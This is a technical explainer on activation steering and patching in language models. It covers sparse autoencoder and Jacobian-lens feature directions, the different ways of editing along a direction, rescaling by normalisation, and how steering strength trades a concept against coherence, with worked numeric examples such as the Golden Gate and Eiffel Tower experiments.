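# Activation steering and patching with dictionary feature directions: how the interventions work and what side effects they have

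## Features, dictionaries and the residual stream

Activation steering and activation patching change what a language model does by editing the vectors it computes as it processes a text, without changing its trained weights. Steering adds a chosen direction to one of these vectors. Patching replaces the vector, or part of it, with its value on another input. Dictionary-based versions of both methods need directions that correspond to something recognisable, such as a topic or a language. They take these directions from a dictionary, which is a large set of vectors that can be added together, a few at a time, to approximate the model's internal states. Sparse autoencoders and transcoders learn such dictionaries from data. The Jacobian lens, which researchers at the AI company Anthropic introduced in 2026, computes one from the model's derivatives, with an entry for every token in the vocabulary.

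### The residual stream

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps one vector, called the residual stream (h), at each token position. The stream begins as the token's embedding, a vector the model has learned for that token, and each layer adds its output to it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe the stream as a communication channel. It does no processing itself, and at any depth it is the sum of the embedding and the outputs of all the layers so far. It has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones.

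Layers read from the residual stream by taking inner products. A neuron with weight vector w receives the input ⟨w, h⟩, which is the sum of the coordinate-by-coordinate products of w and the stream vector h. The input therefore depends on how far h extends along w, and changing h at right angles to w does not affect it. This is only approximately true in real models, which rescale h before each reading. Layers write to the stream by adding vectors to it. What one layer adds stays in the sum unless a later layer adds its negative, and Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some neurons do this. A vector that a researcher adds at layer 10 stays in the sum in the same way, and every later layer reads it along with the rest.

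After the last layer, the model multiplies h by the unembedding matrix, W_U, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary. This gives each token a score, called a logit, which is the inner product of h and that token's row. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities for the next token.

The individual coordinates of h have no special meaning. If you rotate the whole space and rotate the weights of every layer to match, the model behaves identically. So anyone looking for concepts in the stream has to look for directions.

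### Concepts as directions, and too many of them

The linear representation hypothesis holds that models store concepts in this way. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, split it into two claims that researchers often run together. Call a property of the input, such as being about dogs, a feature, and let z₁, z₂ and so on be the strengths of the features in a given text. Linear representation says that the activation is a weighted sum of feature directions:

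h = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + z_m d_m

Linear accessibility says that later layers can recover each feature's strength with one inner product. For every feature i, there is a probe vector e_i such that ⟨e_i, h⟩ is close to z_i. The first claim makes steering plausible, because adding more of d_i then amounts to increasing the strength of feature i. Linear accessibility makes it plausible that the rest of the model will respond to that increase.

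A space of n dimensions has room for only n directions that are orthogonal (at right angles to one another), and language seems to involve far more concepts than a network has dimensions. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) proposed that networks fit in more concepts by using directions that are only almost orthogonal, which they called superposition. They trained small networks to compress a list of features into fewer dimensions and then reconstruct it. When most features were active on every input, a network with two dimensions and five features represented the two most important features orthogonally and dropped the other three. When features were rarely active, networks represented more features than they had dimensions, using directions that were not all orthogonal.

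The price is interference. Put the sum for h into the probe for feature i and the reading comes out as

⟨e_i, h⟩ = z_i⟨e_i, d_i⟩ + the sum, over every other active feature j, of z_j⟨e_i, d_j⟩

so each active feature leaks a little into the readings of the others. Sparsity keeps this tolerable, because few features are active together. Garg and colleagues worked out how much room it buys. If at most k of m features are active at once, a width of order k² log m is enough for linear reading, and they proved a lower bound that nearly matches. The number of features can thus grow exponentially with the width of the stream, but doubling the number active at once roughly quadruples the width needed. With non-linear decoding, the required width grows only in proportion to k.

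Researchers dispute how well the hypothesis fits real models. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) judges the strong version, in which every feature is a clean and universal direction, almost certainly false for transformers, but grants that straight lines approximate some features well over a useful range. *How to track your tangent space* (2026) offers a weaker version in which some features trace curved surfaces. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) doubts that the hypothesis, as commonly stated, is falsifiable. Steering can work even if the hypothesis holds only partly. It requires movement along the chosen direction to have a roughly proportional effect over the distances used in practice, which researchers can check one direction at a time.

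### Sparse autoencoders

Nobody hands the researcher the directions d_i. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that tries to find them by rewriting activations as short sums. In the standard form, which *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) sets out in slightly different letters, it has two steps:

f(h) = σ(Eh + b)

h ≈ Df(h) + c

The encoder first turns the activation into a list of m feature activations, where m is much larger than the width of the stream. The function σ sets most of them to zero. The simplest choice, ReLU, zeroes anything negative, while a variant called TopK keeps only the few largest values. The decoder then adds up the columns of D, each weighted by its feature's activation, plus a constant vector c. Training rewards both accurate reconstruction and sparse lists.

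The two goals conflict, so the rebuilding is never perfect, as *Methodological disaster zone*, a critique on a Stanford website, points out. The exact equation needs an error term:

h = Df(h) + c + r

Here r is the part of the activation h that the dictionary fails to reconstruct. Replacing h with the SAE's reconstruction deletes r, which changes the model's computation before any feature is edited. Adding r back, or adding only the intended change to the original h, avoids this. r is more than noise, since Engels and colleagues could predict substantial parts of it from the original activation (cited in Duan, 2026, *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*).

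### The direction that detects and the direction that writes

Every SAE feature has two vectors. The encoder direction e_i, a row of E, is used to compute whether the feature is active. The decoder direction d_i, a column of D, is what an active feature adds to the sum. The two directions can differ, even in two dimensions.

Garg and colleagues use the features "cat" and "happy" as an illustration. Suppose the model writes cat along (1, 0) and happy along (0.6, 0.8). Both have length one and they overlap, with an inner product of 0.6. A text with cat at strength 2 and happy at strength 1 gives

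h = 2·(1, 0) + 1·(0.6, 0.8) = (2.6, 0.8)

Using cat's own decoder direction as the detector gives 2.6, which is too high because it includes part of happy's contribution. A good detector is tilted away from the directions of features it might confuse with its own. For cat, the vector (1, −0.75) has an inner product of 1 with cat's direction and 0 with happy's, so it returns exactly 2. For happy, the matching detector is (0, 1.25), which returns exactly 1.

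Because of that lean, the encoder direction is a poor choice for adding a feature to h. Adding cat's decoder direction, (1, 0), raises the cat reading by 1 and leaves happy unchanged. Adding cat's encoder direction, (1, −0.75), raises cat by about 1.56 but also lowers happy by about 0.94, which removes most of it. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) argues on similar grounds that the decoder holds the natural feature directions, since the encoder may reflect more than the signal of interest.

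With only two features, the detectors can be perfect. Once features outnumber dimensions, no choice of encoder directions removes every overlap, though a negative bias b can keep small overlaps from activating a feature. The angle between a feature's encoder and decoder directions also varies. Garg and colleagues proved that the two can be almost at right angles while linear reading still works, but not if both vectors have lengths close to one. They think the old debate over which is the "true" feature direction rests on a confusion, because a feature has one direction for representing it and another for reading it.

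In real dictionaries, a feature's encoder and decoder directions can carry different information. Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, compared each encoder direction with the embeddings of input tokens and each decoder direction with the unembedding rows of output tokens. They then counted the features whose best-matching tokens formed a coherent group. In Llama-3.1-8B, features with coherent encoder matches were mostly in early layers, with very few after the first third of the network. The share with coherent decoder matches was near zero at the first layer and above 50% at the last. In Gemma 2 models, whose SAEs have closely aligned encoder and decoder directions, the encoder and decoder matches showed much the same pattern as each other. Differences between the two directions complicate labelling, because people usually name a feature after the texts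 that activate it, which describes the encoder direction, while steering uses the decoder direction.

A transcoder uses a sparse list of features, as an SAE does, but instead of reconstructing an activation, it is trained to approximate the output of an MLP layer (a layer that processes each position separately) from that layer's input. Its encoder directions therefore belong to the layer's input and its decoder directions to the layer's output, so there is even less reason than in an SAE to expect the two to match. The decoder directions are still usable for steering because the layer adds its output to the residual stream.

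### The Jacobian lens

The other kind of dictionary starts from the model's output. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) looked for directions in the middle of the network that make the model more likely to produce a given word, either immediately or later in the text.

Their tool is the Jacobian. For a function that takes in many numbers and puts out many numbers, the Jacobian is a table of rates: each entry states how much one output changes per unit of a very small change in one input. The input here is the residual stream at some middle layer and position, and the output is the stream near the end of the network, at the same position or a later one. Such a table is accurate only for tiny changes, and only on the text that produced it. Gurnee and colleagues therefore averaged it over positions and over a thousand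 prompts, to separate a model's general disposition to say a word from the use it happens to be making of the concept in one context. The average, J, is a single matrix for each layer. The J-lens vectors at that layer are the rows of

W_U J

with one row, v_q, for every token q. If someone adds a small vector δ to the stream, the inner product ⟨v_q, δ⟩ estimates how much the logit of q will change on average, leaving aside the final rescaling. For a δ of fixed length the estimate is largest when δ points along v_q itself.

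Like an SAE's decoder directions, these vectors form a dictionary with more entries than dimensions, and *J-Comm* (2026) notes that they are generally not orthogonal. An SAE learns its entries by sparse coding, and someone must then work out what each one means. J-lens vectors need no such training, and each is already labelled with a token. But a word that is more than one token, such as "blackmail", has no vector of its own, and on a transcript about blackmail the lens shows the fragment "black". Gurnee and colleagues also use the same vector, v_q, to measure a concept and to add it, rather than separate vectors for detecting and writing. When they exchange two concepts, they need an extra step to separate the overlapping coordinates.

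Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026) criticise this averaging in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*. They point out that an average Jacobian need not behave like any of the Jacobians it averages, and they show the mismatch in four open models. On their analysis, J most amplifies directions whose effects are large, steady across later positions and similar across contexts. A direction with a strong effect in one context and the opposite effect in another largely cancels out. They also prove that a direction J amplifies strongly may account for arbitrarily little of the variation in a model's activations. Consistent with this, Gurnee and colleagues found that sparse sums of J-lens vectors, typically no more than 25 at a time, never captured more than a tenth of that variation.

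### Controlling a model and testing a hypothesis

People edit activations for two reasons, and the same side effect can be serious for one and trivial for the other. One reason is to change the model's behavior, for example to make it refuse a dangerous request or keep answering in French. For this use, side effects are drawbacks. If the French answers also contain more factual errors, that counts against the edit however well anyone understands the mechanism, and if the answers are good, the mechanism hardly matters. Duan's standard for such uses is that the edit should be predictable and well contained.

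Others want to find out how the model works. They might hypothesize that the model picks a famous author using an internal representation of the passage's language, then change that representation to see whether the author changes. If the edit has a side effect that also influences the choice of author, that side effect could explain the result, which then no longer supports the hypothesis. This is true even if the side effect is too small for users to notice. An edit that ruins the model's punctuation, on the other hand, might be useless in a product but leave the inference intact.

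Controls can rule out some rival explanations. Liu and Deng removed single SAE features by subtracting each one's contribution from the residual stream once, and measured the change in the logit of the token that the feature's decoder direction most favoured. As a control, they removed a second feature that was active at the same position and had a decoder direction of nearly the same length, but favoured no coherent group of tokens. The median change was between 0.8 and 7.1 for the tested features, depending on model and layer, and at most about 0.13 for the control features. So the effect does not come from subtracting an arbitrary vector of that size. But in the last few layers the result follows almost directly from arithmetic, because Liu and Deng chose both the features and the tokens by the match between decoder direction and unembedding row. It confirms what the direction writes,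 but does not show whether the model relies on that direction for the concept in the feature's label.

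## Adding a feature direction to the residual stream

Liu and Deng's subtraction is one of several edits that researchers make along a single dictionary direction. Each edit adds a multiple of the direction to the activation. In some edits the multiple is fixed, and in others it depends on how active the feature already is. Two experiments that both report steering on the same feature can therefore change the activation by quite different amounts.

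### Edits along one direction

Let d be a feature's decoder direction, scaled to unit length, and let f be the feature's activation at the current token, as computed by the SAE's encoder. The experimenter chooses α, c and m, where c is a target activation, not the constant vector in the SAE's decoder. From here on, h·d denotes the inner product written ⟨h, d⟩ above. The last two columns show how much of d each edit adds.

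| Edit | New activation | When f = 0 | When f = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | h + αd | α | α |
| Clamping to c | h + (c − f)d | c | c − 4 |
| Multiplying by m | h + (m − 1)fd | 0 | 4(m − 1) |
| Zeroing | h − fd | 0 | −4 |
| Projecting out | h − (h·d)d | −(h·d) | −(h·d) |

Addition makes the same change at every token. Clamping adds a lot where the feature is absent and little where it is already strong, and it reduces the feature wherever f exceeds c. Multiplication changes only tokens where the feature is active, so doubling a feature for bridges has no effect on a recipe that never activates it. Zeroing is the same as clamping with c = 0 or multiplying with m = 0. Projecting out removes the activation's entire component along d, without using the encoder.

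Clamping a feature from f to c sets its coefficient in the SAE's sum to c, but encoding the edited vector again may not return c. The encoder's value for the feature, before the bias and cut-off, changes by (c − f)⟨e, d⟩, which equals c − f only if the encoder direction e and decoder direction d have an inner product of one. Clamping to a negative value is also possible and adds a negative multiple of d, even though an encoder with a ReLU never outputs negative values.

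Most published work adds a feature direction or clamps the feature's activation. Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) lists multiplication and projection as alternatives its researchers had not tried, along with conditional steering, which changes one feature only when another is active. They worried that addition may produce internal states that are extreme or "ungrammatical" for the model.

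### Why the error term stays

Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, described their clamp on Claude 3 Sonnet, then one of Anthropic's production models, in terms of the whole SAE. They split the activation into the SAE's reconstruction and the error r, changed one feature's activation inside the reconstruction, and added r back unchanged:

(reconstruction − fd + cd) + r = h + (c − f)d

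The reconstruction cancels out of the final formula. If c equals f, the model runs exactly as it would have without the SAE.

Passing on only the edited reconstruction would instead give h − r + (c − f)d, and the missing error r can be large. The SAEs that Templeton and colleagues trained explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations, leaving up to 35% in the error. Length scales with the square root of variance, so r can be about 0.59 times as long as the activation's typical distance from its mean, which is comparable to a strong steering edit. For such an experiment, the model running on the unedited reconstruction would be a fairer baseline than the original model.

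Zeroing a feature while keeping the error r may not remove the whole concept, because r may contain part of it that the dictionary failed to capture. The encoder can also underestimate f. Templeton and colleagues note that their sparsity penalty makes the SAE systematically underestimate active features, so subtracting fd tends to remove too little.

### Zeroing a feature and projecting out its direction

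Zeroing and projecting out both sound like deleting a feature, but they give the same result only when h·d equals f. Suppose feature i is active at 4 and feature j at 5, that nothing else is active, and that their unit directions have a cosine similarity of 0.2. Then

h = 4d_i + 5d_j

h·d_i = 4 + 5 × 0.2 = 5

Zeroing feature i subtracts 4d_i and leaves 5d_j, whose inner product with d_i is 1. Projecting out d_i subtracts 5d_i, which brings the inner product to 0 by also removing feature j's contribution to it.

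In coordinates, with d_i = (1, 0) and d_j = (0.2, 0.98), the activation starts at (5, 4.9). Zeroing feature i gives (1, 4.9), which is exactly the activation with feature j alone. Projecting out d_i gives (0, 4.9), which is no longer a multiple of d_j, and its inner product with d_j is 4.8 instead of 5.

Zeroing thus shows what happens without this feature's contribution, provided the SAE has measured that contribution correctly. Projecting out tests more broadly whether the model depends on anything along d_i. It also removes what the encoder underestimated and what remains in the error term along d_i, but it removes part of every other feature that overlaps with d_i. Anthropic likewise describes projective steering as affecting several correlated features.

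On tokens where the feature is inactive, zeroing the feature changes nothing, but projecting out its direction still changes the activation whenever h·d is not zero. If h·d is negative, projecting out adds a positive multiple of d. When an experiment projects out a direction at every token, part of the effect may therefore come from tokens unrelated to the feature's label.

### From activation addition to Golden Gate Claude

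Researchers were adding directions to the residual stream before they had large feature dictionaries. Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, made their directions from contrasting prompts. They ran a model on "Love" and on "Hate", subtracted the second set of activations from the first at a chosen layer, multiplied the difference by an injection coefficient, and added the result while the model processed a new prompt. Given the prompt "I hate you because", the steered model produced a declaration of love. A wedding vector, added at its most effective layer in GPT-2-XL (1.5 billion parameters), raised the share of completions that mentioned weddings from about 2% to over 90%.

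Templeton and colleagues did something similar with SAE features, clamping them at the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet. They expressed each clamp value as a multiple of the feature's highest activation on the SAE's training data. When they set a feature that was active on mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge to 10 times its maximum, the model described itself as the bridge. Another feature was active on errors in code. At 3 times its maximum, the model made up an error message for a program that had no bug, and at −5 times, it gave the output that a buggy program would have produced without the bug. Clamping an addition feature to 5 times its maximum led the model to report that code multiplying 1 by 2 prints 3.

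These values lie far outside the range that the features reach on ordinary text, but Templeton and colleagues found that they usually had to go that far to get interesting results. They suspected this was because a concept normally activates several related features together, while clamping changes only one. At around 100 times the maximum, the model typically produced nonsense, such as repeating one token forever.

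In May 2024 Anthropic put a version of Claude online for 24 hours with its Golden Gate Bridge feature clamped, without retraining the model or adding instructions to the prompt. According to Anthropic's *Golden Gate Claude*, the model told people who asked how to spend $10 to drive across the bridge and pay the toll, and it wrote a love story about a car longing to cross the bridge on a foggy day. The demonstration showed that clamping one feature can dominate what a large model talks about, but it included no measurements of how the model's answers suffered.

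### Which layer and which tokens

The usual advice is to steer in the middle of the network. Templeton and colleagues chose the halfway point because they expected abstract features there. But when Turner and colleagues tested their wedding vector at successive layers of a 48-layer model, it already worked at the first layer, was most effective at layer 6 and became less effective after that. The choice may also depend on which layers have a trained SAE.

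The choice of tokens matters because an edit at a single token can influence everything that follows, but only through attention, the part of each layer that carries information from earlier positions to later ones. *Steering Awareness* (2025) describes adding a contrast vector at only the last token of the prompt, about two-thirds of the way through the network. Turner and colleagues also edited only some positions, those where their short contrast prompts lined up with the new prompt.

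Editing every token is more common with SAE features. Templeton and colleagues clamped features at every position, so their edit also changed how the model processed the user's question. A different answer could mean that the edit made the model more likely to discuss the concept, or that it made the model misinterpret the question. Anthropic recognised this problem in its own experiments and suggested steering only the response tokens, which it had not yet tried. This would leave the processing of the question unchanged, but the edit at each generated token would still affect later tokens.

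### What a coefficient of 10 means

The same α can be a small change in one model and a large one in another, because the length, or norm, of the residual stream vector h differs widely between models. In *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026) measured the average norm of h at the layers they steered in three small open models, and found about 1,577 in Qwen3-1.7B, 772 in Gemma-2-2B and 35 in Llama-3.1-8B. Adding a vector of length 10 therefore changes the Qwen activation by 0.6% of its norm and the Llama activation by 29%. Norms also tend to grow with depth, so the same α is usually weaker at a later layer of the same model.

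Researchers have several ways of making the number comparable:

- Templeton and colleagues used multiples of the feature's own maximum activation. This suits a comparison of features within one SAE, but the number does not reveal how large the edit is next to the rest of the vector.
- *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) gives strengths in units of the typical scale of activations at the layer. Its first sweep, over 1,000 SAE features, used 0.4, as a compromise between getting an interesting behaviour and keeping the model coherent. For the 40 most effective features it then tried strengths from 0.05 to 0.75 and kept the highest one at which no more than 10% of the output was incoherent.
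- *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) makes the edit proportional to each token's own norm, h + α‖h‖d, and tries α from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. It uses contrast vectors, but the formula works for any direction.

A layer's typical norm depends on which tokens are averaged, which is a problem for the second option but not the last. In Qwen, Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen found an average norm of 1,577 over the prompt, including the fixed tokens of the chat template, but only about 840 over the tokens the model generated. Adding a vector of norm 1,000 at right angles to one of norm 1,577 should multiply the norm by 1.18. They measured 1.57, and they attribute the gap to the lower norms of the generated tokens.

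Steering several features at once also changes the size of the edit, because the sum of several unit directions generally doesn't have unit length. When Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen added three nearly orthogonal unit directions, the sum had a length of 1.91. A joint coefficient of −500 therefore moved the activation by about 955 units, which is comparable to a single-feature edit at −1,000.

### Rescaling by normalisation

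An edit along d leaves the parts of h at right angles to d as they were, at least in the residual stream itself. The next layer reads something else. Most current models apply RMSNorm before every attention and MLP block, an operation that divides the vector by its root-mean-square size and then multiplies each coordinate by a learned weight. Leaving out the weights, it turns h into

√n · h / ‖h‖

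where n is the number of dimensions. Every vector comes out with the same length, whatever its length was before.

Take an activation of norm 100 and add 50 units of a direction orthogonal to it. The new norm is

√(100² + 50²) = 111.8

Normalisation multiplies the vector by 100/111.8, or 0.894, to bring it back to its original scale. This shrinks the added component from 50 to 44.7. It also shrinks all the original components by 10.6%, including those the edit was not meant to change, such as the components for grammar and the topic of the conversation.

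Removing a component has the opposite effect. Projecting out 50 units from a vector of norm 100 leaves a norm of 86.6, and normalisation then enlarges the remaining components by about 15%. In the Qwen experiment, steering made the vectors 1.57 times as long, so after normalisation the original components reach the next block at about 64% of their former size. This agrees with the cosine similarity of 0.64 that Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen measured between the activations before and after steering.

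Because normalisation preserves only the vector's direction, these edits can also be seen as rotations. *Angular Steering* (2025) makes this argument for both addition and projection. Adding a positive multiple of d turns h towards d within the plane that contains them both, but no coefficient can turn it all the way around. In the example above, adding a vector of norm 50 to an activation of norm 100 turns the activation by 26.6 degrees. Projecting out d always leaves h at 90 degrees to d. *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* (2026) experimentally separates the changes in angle and length that addition causes. Adding a contrast vector to reach a chosen angle and then restoring the original length gives the same result as a rotation.

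When plain addition makes the residual stream vector longer, the blocks after the edit still write outputs of roughly their usual size, so their contributions count for less at the next normalisation. Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026) proved in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* that as α increases, the final logits approach those the steering direction would produce by itself, and in the limit the prompt has no influence on them. This happens because normalised inputs keep the later layers' total contribution bounded, while αd grows without limit.

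### Why more steering stops helping

Well before that limit, the effect of steering usually rises, peaks and falls. Part of the reason is competition between tokens in the softmax. Suppose each unit of steering raises the logit of token z by a fixed amount s_z. The rate at which the logarithm of that token's probability changes is then

s_z − s̄

where s̄ is the average of these amounts over the vocabulary, weighted by the current probabilities. As α grows, probability moves to the tokens with the largest s_z, so s̄ rises. A token gains for as long as it is ahead of the average and starts losing once the average has overtaken it.

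For example, suppose a vocabulary has three tokens, "the", "tower" and "Eiffel", with probabilities of 90%, 9% and 1% before steering and s_z equal to 0, 1 and 2. At α = 2, "tower" rises to 32% and "Eiffel" to 26%. At α = 5, "tower" falls to 6% and "Eiffel" rises to 94%, so the stronger steering puts nearly all the probability on one of the two related words.

Taimeskhanov and colleagues proved that nearly all tokens follow this rise and fall in a simplified model where the edited vector goes straight to the logits. They also derived how steering affects cross-entropy, the average negative log-probability that a model assigns to the token that actually comes next. For small α, the increase in cross-entropy is proportional to α², so halving α cuts the increase to a quarter. Because their model starts out perfectly trained, any shift raises its cross-entropy.

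Their experiments on eleven language models used contrast vectors for concepts such as joy and evil. Token probabilities peaked as predicted. Cross-entropy on a million tokens of web text was U-shaped around a steering strength of zero and levelled off at large strengths, where the output hardly depends on the prompt. As steering strength increased, the share of responses that a second language model judged to contain the concept usually rose along an S-shaped curve. In some settings it fell instead, when punctuation marks became the most likely tokens.

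SAE features show a similar pattern, although the theory does not cover them directly. In *Key Path Identification for Resolving Knowledge Conflicts via SAE-based Steering* (2026), the number of answers that steering revised rose to roughly a single peak and then fell as the strength increased. In some settings the experimenters chose strengths away from the peak because checks for side effects gave worse results there. Anthropic tested 29 features of Claude 3 Sonnet at factors between −20 and 20 and found that factors from −5 to 5 did little harm to the model's general knowledge for any of them. The researchers were surprised that one range worked for all 29, and later work on smaller models has had less success.

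Steering strength may be too high even when the output looks coherent. Many studies detect breakdown by looking for loops and abnormal lengths. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen found settings in which such checks detected no breakdown, although the variety of words in the output had dropped to a third of normal. As a control, they also steered along random directions that distorted the activations as much as their feature directions did. This also reduced the variety of words, but it produced placeholder text in only 6 of 2,400 completions, compared with 7 of 72 when they suppressed three features together. The damage therefore depends on both the size and the direction of the edit.

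### The Eiffel Tower Llama

*The Eiffel Tower Llama* (Louapre, 2025), an attempt to repeat the Golden Gate demonstration on an open model, is the most detailed public account of steering strength for a single SAE feature. Louapre used Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and a published SAE for layer 15 of its 32 layers, in which he found one feature that was clearly about the Eiffel Tower. The feature's highest recorded activation was 4.77, while the model's activations at layer 15 had a typical norm of about 15.

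He added the feature's decoder direction with coefficients from 0 to about 15 and generated answers to 50 ordinary instructions at each coefficient. A language model gave each answer three grades from 0 to 2, for referring to the Eiffel Tower, following the instruction and being fluent. He combined the grades using their harmonic mean, which is zero if any grade is zero. He also tracked the share of repeated three-word sequences and how improbable the text was under the unsteered model.

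Below α = 5, steering had almost no effect. The answers were good and did not mention the tower. Between α = 5 and α = 10, the model mentioned the tower more often, but its fluency and instruction-following fell rather abruptly at around α = 7 to 9. Above α = 10, it mentioned the tower less often because it was writing strings such as "E E E E E" instead of sentences.

The best value was 8.5, a little over half the layer's typical norm and about 1.8 times the feature's maximum activation. Even at this value, the steered model averaged only 1.03 for the concept, 1.35 for following instructions and 0.78 for fluency on a further 400 instructions. The harmonic mean of the three scores averaged 0.44 per answer, compared with 1.67 for the unsteered model with a system prompt telling it to mention the Eiffel Tower. Since the harmonic mean for a single answer is either zero or at least 1, an average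 of 0.44 means that more than half of the steered answers scored zero on at least one of the three measures.

The best coefficient also depends on the prompt, which the averages don't show. Asked who it was, the model claimed to be a large metal structure at α = 8 and produced repetitive gibberish at 11. Asked for business ideas, it showed no obvious effect at 8 and brought up the Eiffel Tower at 11, so neither coefficient worked for both prompts. This matches the theory of Taimeskhanov and colleagues, in which each token's peak depends on the context.

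Louapre could not explain why Claude could be steered at ten times a feature's maximum activation. On Llama, that would be a coefficient of nearly 48, more than three times the activation norm at that layer, and anything above 20 almost always produced gibberish. The difference may be partly due to the units, since ten times a feature's maximum can still be a moderate edit if that maximum is small compared with the activation norm. Model size could also matter.

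He then clamped the feature to 8.5 instead of using plain addition, which increased references to the tower without making the other scores worse. A lower sampling temperature and a penalty on repeated tokens improved fluency. Steering up to eight Eiffel Tower features across four layers helped only marginally, perhaps because the features were redundant or because the noisy scores kept the search from finding the best combination of coefficients.

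The result for clamping contradicts *AxBench* (2025), a benchmark of steering methods on Gemma 2 models, where clamping did worse than addition on average. A clamping variant that raises a feature to the target but never lowers it scored 0.090 out of 2, compared with 0.165 for addition. The two studies used different models, SAEs and concepts, and Louapre tested only one concept. The choice of feature also matters. *Steering LLMs?* got much better scores on the same benchmark by selecting features differently.

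Louapre suggests that clamping might help either by preventing the feature from becoming too strong once the model has started writing about the tower, or by overcoming other features that suppress the concept. The formula h + (c − f)d favours the first explanation. Since f is never negative, this clamp never adds more than a plain addition of size c, and it adds less where the text has already activated the feature. It therefore cannot counter suppression at that layer more strongly than plain addition does.

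## Swapping the coordinates of two features

Louapre searched for a steering coefficient and found one that worked on some prompts but failed on others. Activation patching doesn't require this search because it takes the new values from activations the model has produced. A coordinate swap is a narrow form of patching that uses a single activation. The experimenter measures how much of the activation lies along each of two feature directions, then exchanges the two amounts.

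### From whole activations to two coordinates

In its simplest form, activation patching uses two prompts. Suppose a model completes "The capital of France is" with "Paris" and "The capital of China is" with "Beijing". The experimenter runs the second prompt, saves the residual stream vector at one layer and one token position, and pastes it over the matching vector while the model processes the first prompt. If the model now outputs "Beijing", the information that distinguishes the two answers passes through that layer and position.

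The pasted vector also carries everything else the model had computed about the second prompt at that point, so the result does not reveal which part of it mattered. A narrower patch replaces only the part of the activation that lies in a chosen subspace, such as the plane that contains two feature directions. If P is the projection onto the subspace and h₂ is the activation from the other prompt, the patched activation is

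h + P(h₂ − h)

and everything at right angles to the subspace keeps its value.

A coordinate swap also changes the activation only within a plane, but it takes the new concept's strength from the old concept rather than from h₂, so it needs no second run. If h contains "France" at strength 5 and almost no "China", the swapped activation contains "China" at strength 5 and almost no "France". The swap also keeps the edit to a size already present in the activation, provided that a strength of 5 means roughly the same thing for both concepts.

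### The procedure

Gurnee and colleagues swap J-lens vectors. They choose a source token s, for the concept they want to take out, and a target token t, for the one they want to put in. At each layer they edit, they then do the following:

1. Place the two J-lens vectors side by side as the columns of a matrix, V = [v_s v_t].
2. Compute c = V⁺h, where V⁺ is the pseudoinverse of V. The result is a pair of coefficients, c_s and c_t.
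3. Exchange the two entries, which gives σ(c) = (c_t, c_s).
4. Set the new activation to h' = h + V(σ(c) − c).

The pseudoinverse finds the two coefficients for which c_s v_s + c_t v_t comes as close as possible to h. Plain inner products would mix the two concepts whenever their vectors overlap, as with "cat" and "happy" earlier. For vectors of length one with cosine similarity ρ, the correction is

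c_s = (h·v_s − ρ h·v_t) / (1 − ρ²)

and the formula for c_t has s and t exchanged. If the vectors are orthogonal, ρ is zero and the coefficients are just the inner products.

The correction accounts only for the overlap between these two vectors. A third concept that overlaps with v_s can still raise c_s on a token where the source concept is absent. The swap would then add some of the target concept even though there is no source concept to replace. An SAE encoder is trained to account for all the features in its dictionary, so someone swapping two SAE features could use the encoder's activations in place of c_s and c_t and leave the rest of the algebra unchanged.

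### One addition along a difference vector

Writing out the last step shows that the swap is a kind of additive steering:

V(σ(c) − c) = (c_t − c_s)v_s + (c_s − c_t)v_t

= (c_s − c_t)(v_t − v_s)

The edit always points from the source vector towards the target vector. Its size is the difference between the two coefficients, so it depends on the input, whereas in ordinary steering the experimenter chooses the size.

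A swap hardly changes an activation that contains neither concept, since both coefficients are near zero, so it is reasonable to apply it at every token position of a prompt. But the edit is also small when the model is using the source concept and v_s is a poor match for the direction it uses. A swap that has no effect may therefore have changed almost nothing in the activation, so it is worth checking the size of c_s − c_t before concluding that the model does not rely on the concept.

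If c_t is larger than c_s, the coefficient is negative and the edit moves the activation away from the target and towards the source. In a prompt that mentions both France and China, a swap meant to turn France into China therefore also turns China into France on tokens where the China coordinate is larger.

Doing the swap twice restores the original activation. The residual stream carries the swapped coefficients to the next layer, so when experimenters edit consecutive layers, as Gurnee and colleagues often do, a second swap would largely undo the first. Gurnee and colleagues describe several of their swaps as clamped, which presumably means that they hold the coefficients at the swapped values in every edited layer.

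### A worked example

Take a space of three dimensions with

v_s = (1, 0, 0)

v_t = (0.6, 0.8, 0)

h = (3, 1, 2)

Both vectors have length one, and their cosine similarity is 0.6. The inner products of h with v_s and v_t are 3 and 2.6, so the formula above gives c_s = (3 − 0.6 × 2.6)/0.64 = 2.25 and c_t = (2.6 − 0.6 × 3)/0.64 = 1.25. As a check, 2.25v_s + 1.25v_t = (3, 1, 0), the part of h in the plane of the two vectors.

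Swapping the coefficients gives 1.25v_s + 2.25v_t = (2.6, 1.8, 0). The third coordinate lies outside the plane and stays at 2, so h' = (2.6, 1.8, 2). The difference formula gives the same result, because c_s − c_t is 1 and v_t − v_s is (−0.4, 0.8, 0).

A cruder edit subtracts the activation's projection onto v_s and adds the same amount of v_t. Here the projection is 3v_s. Subtracting it leaves (0, 1, 2), and adding 3v_t gives (1.8, 3.4, 2). This edit moves the activation along the same difference vector as the swap, but three times as far. It overshoots because the projection of 3 includes some of the target's contribution, and because the edit does not adjust for the target concept already present.

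| Edit | New activation | c_s | c_t | Norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (3, 1, 2) | 2.25 | 1.25 | 3.74 |
| Swap | (2.6, 1.8, 2) | 1.25 | 2.25 | 3.74 |
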